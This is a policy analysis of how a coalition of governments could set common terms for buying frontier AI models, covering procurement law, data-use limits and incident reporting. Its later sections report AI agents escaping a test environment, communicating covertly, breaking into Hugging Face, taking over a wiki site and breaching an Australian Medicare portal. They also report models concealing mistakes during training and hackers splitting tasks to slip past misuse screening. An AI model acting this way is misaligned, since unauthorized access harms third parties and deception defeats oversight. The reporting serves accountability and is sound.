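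The proposal's security provisions could help a coalition more. Loyens & Loeff describes a broad list of security interests that buyers would have to consider, including cybersecurity and harmful strategic dependencies. Buyers could also exclude a supplier on security grounds or end its contract. McCann FitzGerald explains that, in the leaked version, a buyer could exclude a company it considered not reliable enough to address such risks. That test applies to the company as a whole, so a developer with a record of poor security might fail it even if its product was sound. McCann FitzGerald expects buyers to have trouble applying the test consistently.

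### World trade rules and the United Kingdom

Many likely members of a coalition have also signed the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement, which opens each member's listed public contracts to suppliers from the other members. The United States is a member, and according to Mondaq's *The EU Public Procurement Act* (2026), many American suppliers would probably keep their access to EU contracts under the proposed regulation. A European coalition therefore couldn't simply reserve contracts covered by the agreement for Mistral.

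Several articles of the agreement have a similar effect to the EU's requirement of a link to the subject matter, though none takes exactly that form. Article VIII limits conditions for participation to those essential to ensure that a supplier has the legal, financial, commercial and technical capacity to do the work. Article X allows technical specifications about safety and about how a supplier produces or provides a service, as long as they do not create unnecessary obstacles to trade. Buyers should base the specifications on international standards where these exist.

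How far the WTO's procurement agreement lets a buyer regulate a supplier's other business remains unsettled. Massachusetts passed a law in 1996 that penalized bidders for doing business in Burma, and the European Communities and Japan challenged it under an earlier version of the agreement. They suspended the case, and the WTO panel lapsed in 2000 without ruling. The US Supreme Court struck down the law that year because it conflicted with federal sanctions policy, not because of trade rules.

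Governments have more freedom in security cases. Article III lets a government take any action it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests when it buys arms, or when the purchase is indispensable for national security or defense. The phrase "it considers necessary" leaves much to the government's judgment. A panel might still ask whether the purchase was indispensable, which is easier to show for an intelligence service's model than for a tax office's writing assistant. No panel appears to have ruled on the point.

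The UK's Procurement Act 2023 replaced the rules Britain had inherited from the EU. Under section 23, award criteria must relate to the subject matter of the contract and be clear, measurable and proportionate. Under section 22, conditions of participation must be a proportionate way to ensure that suppliers can perform the contract. The Act has no direct counterpart to Article 70, so a British buyer may have more freedom to put a company-wide demand into the contract itself than to award points for it. That reading is plausible, but the Act has applied only since February 2025 and the courts have not yet tested it. A buyer can also exempt a contract from the Act if it determines that doing so is in the interests of national security.

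### Commercial terms in the United States

American agencies face a different limit, based on what commercial customers normally accept. Under a 1994 statute and Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the US government's main purchasing rulebook, a contract for a commercial product or service should, as far as practicable, contain only clauses that the law requires or that match customary commercial practice. Under the long-standing text of Part 12, an official needs a waiver to include a term that conflicts with that practice. Suppliers can enforce this rule. In *CGI Federal v. United States* (2015), a federal appeals court held that the Medicare agency had broken it by imposing payment terms inconsistent with commercial practice.

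An off-the-shelf frontier model is presumably a commercial product or service. Few private customers could make a developer delay a release for testing, so an American agency would probably need a waiver to demand it. Agencies could need fewer waivers over time, though, because a security promise becomes customary once developers routinely make it to banks.

The conflict between government and commercial terms intensified over GSA's clause on protecting government data in AI systems. A June 2026 draft placed the clause in the highest tier of the contract's order of precedence, the ranking that determines which text applies when two conflict. The clause would therefore override the vendor's own policies and commercial agreements. GSA had overridden selected vendor terms for years, such as promises that the government would indemnify the vendor, but this override would be much broader.

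The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a trade association for firms that sell commercial products to the US government, set out the industry's objections in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). Many of its members resell or integrate models they did not build, so they would owe the government duties that the developer had never agreed to help them meet. For example, within 30 days of the award they would have to certify whether the model had been configured to comply with foreign laws or policies, information that developers typically don't share with customers. The association wanted GSA to limit the override to terms on the security, integrity and confidentiality of government data. It also asked that vendors not be liable when a developer refused to cooperate.

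GSA issued the final clause on September 28, effective October 19. According to a law firm's summary published by Mondaq (2026), the clause now supplements the standard commercial terms rather than replacing them, and gives way to applicable law and mandatory contract clauses. It still overrides all of the vendor's commercial agreements, and the firm expects the industry's concerns to persist. No court has yet decided whether such a broad override is compatible with Part 12.

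The association has a good point about resellers, since an order of precedence can't bind a developer that didn't sign the contract. The objection is much weaker when the buyer contracts directly with the developer. Either way, a coalition would need some override of the developer's terms of service, which could otherwise cancel what the pooled term granted.

The Pentagon can avoid Part 12 by using Other Transaction agreements, a flexible type of deal used for prototypes, among other things. Tillipman explains that these agreements fall outside the FAR, so the parties negotiate the terms themselves. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement of this kind with a ceiling of $200 million. The usual statutory process for contract disputes doesn't apply either, so the parties have to write their own remedies into the agreement. A pooled term that relied on the standard American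 remedies could therefore leave the buyer without any.

### Three drafts of one demand

A coalition worried about the theft or misuse of frontier models could word its demand narrowly or broadly. The table shows whether procurement law would likely allow each wording in an ordinary civilian purchase. No court has ruled on any of them.

| Draft | EU | WTO agreement | United Kingdom | US commercial contract |
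|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Secure the weights of the model you supply to us" | Probably lawful | Probably lawful | Probably lawful | Possible, but may need a waiver |
| "Secure all your weights" | Probably unlawful | Doubtful | Doubtful as an award criterion, uncertain as a contract term | Probably needs a waiver |
| "Let institutes test every model you release" | Probably unlawful | Doubtful | Doubtful as an award criterion, uncertain as a contract term | Probably needs a waiver |

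"Secure the weights of the model you supply to us" is linked to the subject matter of the contract because protecting the weights is part of how the developer provides the service. The clause can probably cover every copy of the supplied model, although this is an argument by analogy. A theft from a bank's servers, for example, would expose the ministry's model too. A developer might cite the electricity case and argue that copies serving banks concern other customers, but in that case the power that other customers received made no difference to the Austrian buyer.

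The word "secure" is too vague, as "socially responsible business" was in the coffee case. The coalition should list the protections it wants and accept equivalent proof. Naming one of RAND's security levels, which grade how capable an attacker a developer can stop, would risk repeating the province's mistake with the labels. Article 42 of the directive also requires a specification about how a seller provides its service to be proportionate to the contract's value and objectives. A small agency buying 200 licenses would struggle to justify demanding defenses against a foreign intelligence service. A joint order would have a larger value to set against the cost of those defenses, which gives governments a legal reason to buy together as well as use the same wording.

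A demand to "secure all your weights" also covers models that the coalition isn't buying, so it looks like the general corporate policy that recital 97 excludes. A developer that objected could challenge the tender as well as refuse to bid. The coalition could keep much of the demand by covering every copy of the supplied model, plus any earlier version or other file from which someone could rebuild it. That would still leave out unrelated research models, which may be the most dangerous ones the developer has.

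To reach those models, an EU government would have to rely on a security exception. The EU treaties and Article 15 of the directive allow one for essential security interests, but only if less intrusive measures would not be enough. Austria tried to use it to hire one company, without a tender, to print passports and other official documents. In *Commission v Austria* (2018), the Court of Justice rejected this because Austria had not shown that a tender with confidentiality requirements would have failed to protect its security interests. A government that wanted to secure a developer's unsold models would likewise be asked why it needed a contract and not a law. Its case would be strongest for a model that handles military secrets. A separate EU directive on defense purchases also expressly lets buyers set security requirements for classified information. The new regulation would leave those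 defense rules in place, according to the European Commission's leaked *Explanatory Memorandum*.

The demand "let institutes test every model you release" has the same defect, because the coalition may never buy some of those models. The easiest fix is to make it a delivery condition, such as "let institutes test each model before you supply it to us". Public buyers routinely test what they buy, and the directive's definition of a technical specification includes testing methods. The buyer would still need to announce the test in the tender documents and apply it equally to every bidder.

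The coalition could also buy access to everything the developer offers during the contract, including future models. Each publicly released model would then be part of the contract's subject matter. Buyers have wide freedom to decide what they need, but the need would have to be real, and a court might object if a ministry bought access to video generators only to get them tested.

Neither version clearly lets the coalition delay a model's release to everyone else. A developer could argue that testing before delivery protects the ministry just as well as testing before the global launch, so requiring the earlier test would be disproportionate. The coalition could reply that its own systems are at risk as soon as criminals can use the model. This is a serious argument for a model that is good at hacking but a weak one for most others, and it is hard to predict how a court would rule.

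## Limits on what developers may do with government data

Limits on data use raise fewer legal problems than the other candidate terms, and developers lose little by accepting the best-known limit, a ban on training with government data. Deciding what else the term should cover, and how a coalition would detect violations, is harder.

### Seven demands under one name

The most ambitious version so far is GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft clause from March 2026. It protects what the government submits to an AI system and what the system returns, and it combines seven demands that a buyer could also make separately:

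- A training ban forbids the developer to train or improve any model with government data. This includes fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a narrower set of examples.
- A ban on commercial use keeps the data out of advertising, sales and the developer's other business decisions.
- Restricted staff access, which GSA called "eyes off" handling, lets employees read the data only when they must do so to run the service or respond to an incident. They have to log and justify each look, and the government can see the log.
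- Storage limits keep the data on agreed premises or authorized services unless the buyer consents in writing to a move.
- Segregation keeps the data apart from other customers' data, by encryption and access controls if not on separate machines.
- Deletion obliges the developer to erase the data, the backups and anything derived from them when the contract ends, and to certify in writing that it has done so.
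- Protection of usage patterns covers records that reveal how the government uses the system, even if they contain none of its text.

The last and least familiar demand concerns usage metadata, such as how many questions an agency sends and when. Suppose the sanctions unit of a foreign ministry normally sends a model 200 questions a day, then sends 5,000 a day for a week, most of them in Farsi. The developer could guess what the ministry is preparing without reading any of the questions. But a developer needs the same counts and timestamps to bill its customers and plan its computing capacity, so a buyer can't simply forbid it to keep them. The March draft excluded technical data such as processing times, unless they contained "government usage context", a phrase it did not define.

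Limits on where data is stored protect a coalition outside the United States less than they seem to. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities can demand data that an American provider controls, wherever the provider keeps it. In June 2025, a Microsoft France executive told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that US authorities would never obtain French data this way, although he said it had not happened. A coalition concerned about this access has to limit who controls the data as well as where it is stored.

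Deleting government data at the end of a contract gives little protection unless the developer has followed the training ban throughout. A developer can erase a file, but once a model has learned from the file, the only sure way to remove the file's influence is to retrain the model without it.

### From the March draft to the final clause

GSA first circulated a clause in January 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules For LLM Contractors* (2026). The March 6 version, which drew the most attention, was part of a routine update to GSA's Schedule contracts, the standing contracts from which federal agencies order. GSA initially gave companies two weeks to comment, but after strong objections it extended the deadline to April 3 and postponed the clause.

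Some of the March demands had little to do with protecting data. They included an irrevocable license to use the AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" during the contract and a rule that the system must not refuse a task because of the vendor's own policies. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* discusses the draft alongside the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which began with an ultimatum in much the same words.

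The other was a ban on foreign AI, including any component that a non-US entity had made or controlled. It would have shut out Mistral and, if read literally, an American product that contained open-source AI software from a European university.

GSA published a heavily revised draft on June 17 and the final text on September 28. The table compares the March, June and September versions, using the March text and the comparisons in Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), Mondaq and FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. An LLM (large language model) is the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude.

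| Provision | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on government data | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden unless the contract expressly allows it |
| Government's license | Any lawful government purpose | Only the purposes and scope of the contract or order | No return to the March wording |
| Foreign AI | American systems only, with no foreign components | Preference for US models; incidental foreign components allowed | Preference for US models, with lighter rules for fully open ones |
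| Contracts covered | Any contract for "AI capabilities" | Those where an LLM processes government data, except in common products such as word processors | Those where an LLM is a material feature, including document and productivity tools |
| Access to the data | "Eyes off", with every look logged | "Eyes off" | Hosting, support, security and maintenance providers, only as far as the contract requires |
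| Companies bound besides the seller | Any provider of the AI system | Four kinds of company, each with its own clause | Subcontractors that handle government data |

The June draft drew more than 75 comments. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) describes two complaints about who would have to comply. Palantir objected to being held responsible for models it does not control and urged GSA to withdraw the rule. Nvidia worried that the clause would give companies that publish open models duties over government data they never receive. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews proposed that obligations "follow the data, not the model's authorship", and the final clause largely does this.

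The objection most relevant to data limits came from the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which told GSA that resellers and integrators cannot "prevent commercial providers from conducting human content review". This suggests that some developers would have to change their practices to comply with a ban on human review, which is less true of the training ban.

According to Mondaq's *The General Services Administration's LLM Rewrite Shifts The Problem To Implementation* (2026), critics of the training ban think it may make the most capable and up-to-date models harder to use on federal contracts. This seems doubtful, because a developer can supply its newest model without training it on the customer's data. The ban does have a drawback, since a model that is never trained on tax officials' corrections will get better at tax work more slowly. But an agency can still pay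 for a version fine-tuned on its own data and reserved for its exclusive use.

Frontier developers had accepted the ban before GSA drafted its clause. When OpenAI offered ChatGPT Enterprise to federal agencies for $1 in August 2025, it promised not to train on their inputs or outputs, a promise it had already made to business customers.

### What GSA kept and what it gave away

The final clause still contains most of the March data limits. MeriTalk lists the training ban, storage limits, data segregation and deletion among the clause's requirements, and ExecutiveGov's *GSA Memo Sets Data Safeguarding Rules for Contractor LLMs* (2026) also lists bans on using the data for advertising and selling it to third parties. The deletion requirement covers fine-tuned weights, caches, backups and embeddings, according to The Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). Embeddings are lists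 of numbers that represent a text's meaning so that software can search it, and researchers have reconstructed short passages of the original text from them.

GSA's final definition of "government usage context" resembles a test Tillipman proposed at a public hearing in July. The term covers records that exist because the government used the model and that, individually or in combination, reveal how the government works or support a material inference about its nonpublic activities. The sanctions unit's 5,000 daily questions would probably qualify, while one timestamp would not.

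Other changes to the definitions favored vendors, and a coalition should be careful about copying them. The March draft counted metadata, logs, anonymized data and synthetic data as government data. Mondaq reports that the final clause excludes metadata and logs from its definition of outputs, and lists "derivative data" and "analytics" among the materials a contractor may keep as its own. Vendors also keep the rights to general improvements that neither derive from nor reveal government data.

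None of this permits training on government data. But suppose a developer has a model summarize a million government conversations, removes the names and trains its next model on the summaries. The developer could argue that the summaries are its own analytics. A pooled term should explicitly extend the ban to anonymized, summarized and synthetic versions of the data, as the March draft did.

The clause is a class deviation, an agency's decision to depart from its own purchasing regulation for a whole category of contracts. It remains policy until GSA withdraws it or makes it permanent through formal rulemaking, which will include another round of public comment. Contracting officers can add it to existing contracts. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, by the law firm Wiley, notes that GSA planned to introduce the clause for Schedule contracts in a November 6 update.

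This history is encouraging but incomplete evidence of what a large buyer can get. GSA gave up the demands that interfered most with developers' own business and kept the limits on its own data, roughly as one would expect if companies object most to the terms that burden them most. Reactions to the final text were mostly favorable. *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) reports that the Center for Democracy & Technology calls it a significant improvement, but that the Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology trade group, thinks parts of it could still keep companies out of the government market.

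However, the loudest objectors were platform companies, resellers and a chipmaker, not the developers whose agreement matters most. GSA may also have dropped some demands because it changed its mind, not because companies resisted. Better evidence will come when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have to accept the clause in their own contracts or give those contracts up.

### What a buyer can check

A government can verify some of these limits fairly well. An assessor can inspect a computer system to check where the data are stored, who can open them and whether the service separates them from other customers' data. In the United States, assessors do this under FedRAMP, the federal program that authorizes cloud services for agencies, and the GSA clause generally limits data to agreed premises or FedRAMP-authorized services. Certification shows that the right controls were in place at the time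 of the assessment, but it is much weaker evidence of what the developer does with a copy that has left the certified system.

Logs help to catch unauthorized access, but the developer usually writes them. An employee who opens a ministry's files through the normal support tool leaves an entry, but one who copies a whole storage disk may not. According to MeriTalk, the audit trail required by the final GSA clause summarizes the steps an AI system recorded as it worked on a request, such as its searches and reasoning. An agency can use this to trace how the system reached an answer, but not to find out where the agency's question went afterwards.

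For the rest, GSA relies heavily on paperwork. Wiley explains that contractors demonstrate compliance through the terms they pass down to subcontractors, the subcontractors' attestations and records of their own checks. An attestation is a signed statement that a company has complied, so its value depends on what happens to a company that lies. Under the US False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly makes a false claim for payment can owe three times the government's loss, and an employee who reports the fraud can receive a share of the money. This gives the people most likely to know about fraud, such as the engineers who assemble training data, a good incentive to report it. Few other countries have a law as strong, so a coalition would have to write penalties and whistleblower protections into its contracts.

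### Why a training ban is hard to prove from outside

A buyer might try to test compliance with a training ban by giving a later model one of the buyer's documents and measuring how probable the model rates the text. Language models assign a probability to each possible next word, and they tend to give higher probabilities to text they were trained on. Researchers call this kind of test a membership inference attack. Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried several of these attacks on models with up to 12 billion parameters whose training data were public. In most cases the attacks did barely better than guessing.

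There are two main reasons for this. A large model is trained on most documents only once or a few times, among hundreds of billions of words, so each document affects it only slightly. Government documents also resemble other documents, so a model may predict a ministry's letter well simply because it was trained on thousands of similar letters from public websites.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) make a more basic objection in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove That a Model Was Trained on Your Data*. A score suggests that a model was trained on a document only if a model that had never seen the document would be unlikely to get that score. To check this, the buyer would need an otherwise identical model trained without the document, and only the developer could make one.

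Planted text avoids this problem. A ministry could generate 1,000 random phrases of the same form, pick one at random to put in its documents, and keep the other 999 secret. A later model that wasn't trained on those documents would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving the planted phrase a higher probability than all the others. The ministry doesn't need a second model for comparison, because the 999 unused phrases show how the model treats text it has never seen.

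Although the test can show that a developer trained on government data, passing it doesn't prove that the developer didn't. The model may have trained on the document without memorizing the phrase, or the developer may have filtered out odd strings or used only summaries. Many commercial services also don't reveal the probabilities required for the test. The developer could let inspectors examine its training records instead, but the GSA clause has protected trade secrets since June, and an inspector would still have to establish that the records were complete.

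The most reliable solution is for the developer never to receive the data. If a model runs on the government's own machines, as Mistral's will for the French armed forces, the government can block any connection to the developer and monitor the network itself. Hosting by a cloud company gives nearly the same protection. In 2025, Amazon's documentation for Bedrock, its service for renting models, described models running in accounts that their developers could not enter, so the developers saw neither prompts nor answers. The buyer then has to trust Amazon, but an assessor can at least examine Amazon's access.

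### When privacy hides misuse

Keeping the developer away from government data makes misuse harder to detect, because developers look for misuse by examining what customers do. They generally use software that screens each request as it arrives, stored records that reveal patterns over days or weeks, and employees who read suspicious exchanges. A contract that required strict deletion and banned human review would leave only the screening software.

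The software isn't enough on its own. In September 2025, Anthropic discovered that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state were using Claude to attack about 30 organizations, with a few successes. They had split the work into tasks that each looked innocent, and had claimed to be doing legitimate security testing. A hacker with a stolen ministry login could do the same. If the service kept no records, the developer would have little chance of connecting the tasks, and the ministry might never learn which of its accounts the hacker had used.

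Human review matters because false alarms far outnumber real ones. Suppose a ministry sends 200,000 requests a day, of which two are real misuse. A screen that catches 90% of misuse and wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary requests raises about 200 alarms a day, and fewer than two of them are real. If nobody may read the flagged requests, the developer must either block about 200 legitimate requests a day or ignore the alarms. Reading the flagged requests, at three minutes each, takes about ten hours of work a day.

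GSA's March draft did not resolve this conflict. It let a contractor use government data only to perform the contract, to provide support and maintenance, or for purposes the contracting officer had authorized in writing, and it did not list misuse monitoring. Staff could look at data to respond to incidents, and elsewhere the draft used the federal definition of an incident, which includes violations of acceptable use policies. So a contractor could probably read a conversation after an alarm, but it had no clear right to search conversations for patterns the software had missed. The final clause gives security providers access "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract, so the same dispute could arise.

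Developers have mostly handled the conflict in their commercial offers by vetting customers. OpenAI's published terms in 2025 let it keep API prompts and answers for up to 30 days to look for abuse. Approved customers could get zero data retention, which kept their content out of those records, but OpenAI would still keep an image for human review if its scanner detected possible child sexual abuse material. Anthropic's policy at the time let it keep the results of automated safety checks for zero-retention customers, but generally not their conversations. Microsoft let approved Azure OpenAI customers turn off human review and the storage of prompts for abuse monitoring.

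Government editions follow a similar pattern. ChatGPT Gov, which OpenAI launched in January 2025, let agencies run the service inside their own part of Microsoft's cloud and manage its security themselves. This arrangement is reasonable if the developer's main worry is that a customer may be a criminal, since a government agency is unlikely to be one. But it doesn't address misuse by a corrupt official or by someone with a stolen login.

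Zero retention has an advantage over a promise to delete later. In May 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* and others. The duty to preserve new conversations lasted until late September. The order did not affect zero-retention customers, because OpenAI had not stored their conversations.

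Most government offices would do better to keep the records themselves. The developer would automatically screen requests for misuse and, for each alarm, keep only the time, the account and the type of misuse suspected. The buyer would store the full conversations for at least 90 days, the period for which GSA's clause requires contractors to preserve evidence after a security incident. Its staff would check each alarm within a day or two and tell the developer the result. This would give the developer enough information to improve its screening and suspend a stolen account without its employees reading ministry documents.

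This fails if the government is the one misusing the model. A security service that reviews its own alarms could hide the kind of mass surveillance that Anthropic refused to allow the Pentagon. An independent body, such as a data protection authority or a parliamentary oversight committee, could check a sample of those alarms. Otherwise the developer has to take the government's word. Some developers will accept that for an ordinary model but not for one that is unusually good at hacking, so a coalition that refuses all outside review may not get the most capable models.

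### What pooling would add

Developers already accept the training ban, so a coalition would gain little by using its bargaining power to demand it again, except that a contract would turn a company policy into a binding duty. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it would begin training on the conversations of consumers who did not opt out, and would keep those conversations for up to five years. The change did not apply to business or government customers, but it shows how quickly a developer can change a policy when no contract prevents it.

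Small members would benefit most from a pooled term. OpenAI and Microsoft decided which customers could have zero retention, and a small country's health ministry may lack the volume or the lawyers to negotiate for it. A pooled term could make every member's agencies eligible automatically. It could also set up a shared office to review alarms, because an agency that gets five a day can't justify its own team and may stop reading them.

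Planted phrases also work better when more members use them. Suppose the test described above has only a 5% chance of exposing a developer that trained on one ministry's data. If 40 ministries each plant a phrase and the developer trained on all their data, the chance that at least one test succeeds rises to about 87%, provided the tests are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm also rises, to about 4%, so the coalition should repeat a positive test with new phrases before accusing anyone. The contract has to give members access to the probabilities the model assigns to words, because the test can't be run without them.

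Members would find it hardest to agree on storage. France may want its data out of reach of American courts, while another member may be content with an American cloud company that has a data center in that member's country. A common clause can limit data to "services approved by the buyer" and let each government keep its own list. A developer would then have the same contract everywhere but would have to meet up to a dozen different hosting requirements, losing some of the savings that make a pooled term attractive.

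## Notification of incidents

A developer that accepts every limit on data use can still have that data stolen, and a ministry that uses a hosted model would probably not notice unless the developer had to report the theft. Developers already report some incidents to regulators, so the idea is familiar. Deciding which events they must report is harder, as is finding out about those they fail to report.

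### Four kinds of incident

In an AI contract, "incident" can mean at least four things:

- A data breach is an event in which someone reads, changes or destroys the buyer's data without permission, or cuts the buyer off from it.
- Harmful behavior of the supplied system is damage the model does while working for the buyer. For example, an assistant that processes benefit claims might invent missing income figures, so that the agency underpays 3,000 families.
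- An incident elsewhere in the company involves models or systems the buyer does not use. A thief might copy the weights of an unreleased model, or an agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) might leave its test environment.
- A near miss is an event that did no known harm but easily could have.

The same behavior can fall into different categories depending on where it happens. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes models that tried to conceal mistakes and invented missing historical data while OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol. This would be harmful behavior of the supplied system if it happened in a ministry, but during training it is an incident elsewhere in the company, and perhaps only a near miss.

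A duty to report incidents elsewhere in the company is harder to justify under EU procurement law than the other duties, because it applies to the whole company. The coalition still has good reasons to want part of it. If someone steals the weights of a model that ministries use, attackers can search it for weaknesses for as long as they like. A developer's experimental model can also attack a government directly, as one did in Australia in 2026.

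### When the clock starts

A notification duty specifies which events oblige the developer to report and how long it then has to do so. When that period starts can matter more than its length.

Suppose an automated alarm on March 1 shows an unknown account downloading a ministry's files. On March 5 an engineer confirms that an outsider has copied them. On March 19 the developer's lawyers conclude that weak access controls put the company in breach of its contract. If the developer must report within 72 hours of "reasonable suspicion," the deadline is March 4. If it must report within 72 hours of "discovery," the deadline is probably March 8, although the buyer could argue that the alarm was already a discovery. If it must report only breaches of contract, within 72 hours of "actual knowledge" of the breach, the deadline could be as late as March 22.

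GSA's final clause uses two of these phrases. The Legal 500 explains that a contractor has 72 hours from "actual knowledge" to report a material violation of the clause, and 72 hours from "discovery" to report a security incident. The contractor must then send daily updates until it has resolved the incident.

An "actual knowledge" trigger also gives a developer a reason not to look for incidents. US health privacy rules avoid this by treating a contractor as having discovered a breach on the first day it would have known about it with reasonable diligence. They also treat the company as knowing whatever any of its employees or agents knows, other than the person who committed the breach.

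The second of these rules would have mattered in the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of its teams had noticed in late May that agents were leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. The people who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not understand the significance of what the team had seen. If the team's knowledge had counted as OpenAI's, a 72-hour deadline for reporting containment failures would have passed around the end of May, about six weeks before the break-in. A report might not have led anyone to stop the tests, but it would have given someone outside the company a chance to ask about them.

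A "reasonable suspicion" trigger gives the earliest warning but also many false alarms. If a developer gets 1,000 plausible alarms a month and five are real, the coalition receives 995 unnecessary notices. The EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity offers a good compromise, in which a company sends a short warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report about a month later. A coalition could likewise ask for a warning of a few lines once an engineer has checked an alarm and still considers it serious, and let the developer withdraw the warning if it proves wrong.

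### What developers already have to report

The laws and the GSA clause have similar deadlines but overlap less in other respects. The EU Code of Practice is a voluntary document that developers can sign to show how they comply with the AI Act. SB 53 is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act is its New York counterpart, which takes effect in January 2027.

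| Duty | What the developer must report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSA clause | A security incident affecting an LLM used for the contract that may affect government data | 72 hours after discovery | The contracting officer |
| EU AI Act | A serious incident involving a model with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
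| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious cybersecurity breach, a death, or other serious harm | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days respectively, after learning that its model was involved | The same bodies |
| SB 53 | A critical safety incident, such as a death or injury caused by stolen weights or loss of control | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services; for an imminent danger, an appropriate authority |
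| RAISE Act | A critical safety incident, defined much as in California | 72 hours | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services |

A coalition should require the notification period to start once the developer has facts supporting a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. The RAISE Act used this trigger in the version that the legislature passed in 2025. When the governor signed the bill, her office described the period as starting when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, which lets the developer investigate first.

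GSA also narrowed the notification trigger before issuing the final clause. According to Mondaq, the June draft covered any incident affecting a contractor that handled government data, even if the data was unaffected. The final text covers only incidents that could affect the data's confidentiality, integrity or availability. As a result, it may not count as an incident if a supplied model gives thousands of citizens wrong advice. Theft of the model's weights may not count either, because they contain no government data unless the developer has trained on some.

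Another late change lets a contractor reuse, for FedRAMP-authorized services, a report it has already filed under other federal cybersecurity rules. The report must contain substantially the same information, and the contracting officer must receive it at the same time. A coalition could likewise accept copies of reports filed with EU or California authorities, which would remove much of the cost of complying.

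None of the rules in the table clearly covers a near miss. The closest is a category in California's SB 53 for models that deceive their developer, but it applies only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company complies with SB 53 and the EU Code, gives an idea of what "catastrophe" means, referring to a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

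Reporting deadlines can miss less dramatic misconduct. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki site. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI knew about the takeover but did not disclose it, and later said that it was not a security incident and resembled behavior the company had already reported. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the episode was neither the kind of security breach nor the kind of serious harm for which the EU Code sets deadlines.

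OpenAI then published its own rules on September 16. It aims to disclose simple cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases have no fixed timetable, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, and Fried and Sabin report that these will generally involve third parties. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident would have been a complex case. The deadlines are for publishing a report. OpenAI could warn a victim sooner, but the deadlines don't require it to, and a government whose systems an agent has entered needs the warning more than the published report.

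### The Medicare breach

The Australian case shows how little these deadlines can achieve without the right trigger. On June 18, 2026, US time (early June 19 in Australia), OpenAI was testing an agent by having it research medical spending. The agent got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, and opened non-public files. It saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no sign that it had reached patient records.

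Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the rest from government emails that a minister released to parliament. By August 12, OpenAI's security team had documented the breach during a review of billions of past agent runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on September 10, 83 days after the breach. The commonly quoted dates, June 18 and September 10, give 84 days because they mix two time zones.

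For 54 days OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done. It then took another 29 days to tell the agency, which it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. A notification deadline could have shortened only the 29 days. If OpenAI had been required to notify the agency within 72 hours of August 12, the agency would have heard by August 15, still 57 days after the breach.

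The next table treats each set of rules as if an equivalent had applied in Australia at the time, and counts from August 12.

| Duty | Would the breach have triggered it? | Deadline if so |
|---|---|---|
| GSA clause | No, because the agent was not supplied under a contract and the files were not contract data | August 15 |
| EU Code of Practice | Doubtful, because the breach may not have been "serious" | August 17 |
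| SB 53 | No, because nobody was hurt and there was no risk of catastrophe | August 27 |
| RAISE Act | No, for the same reasons | August 15 |
| OpenAI's own framework | Probably, but as a complex case involving a third party | None |

A notification trigger that depends on harm works poorly in this case. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", but he also said the breach was "utterly unacceptable". Governments evidently want to know when an AI agent enters their systems without permission, regardless of what the agent takes. A trigger based on unauthorized access would match that concern better and leave less room for argument about what counts as serious.

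The 29 days also carried a risk of greater harm than actually occurred, because someone with worse intentions could have found the same weakness while the portal was still online. Services Australia took it offline on September 15, 34 days after OpenAI had documented the breach.

### Victims who are not customers

A supply contract would probably not have covered the breach, because OpenAI reached Services Australia while doing research on the web, not as its supplier. Another Australian agency, the Department of Veterans' Affairs, had been trialing a search tool built on an OpenAI model, according to iTnews' *Veterans' Affairs trials AI-enabled search*. An ordinary contract for that tool would have required the seller to report problems with the tool, but not what an unreleased model did to another department's website.

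Services Australia also had no legal authority to compel third parties to share information, iTnews reports in *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*, citing the agency's plans for data breaches at other organizations.

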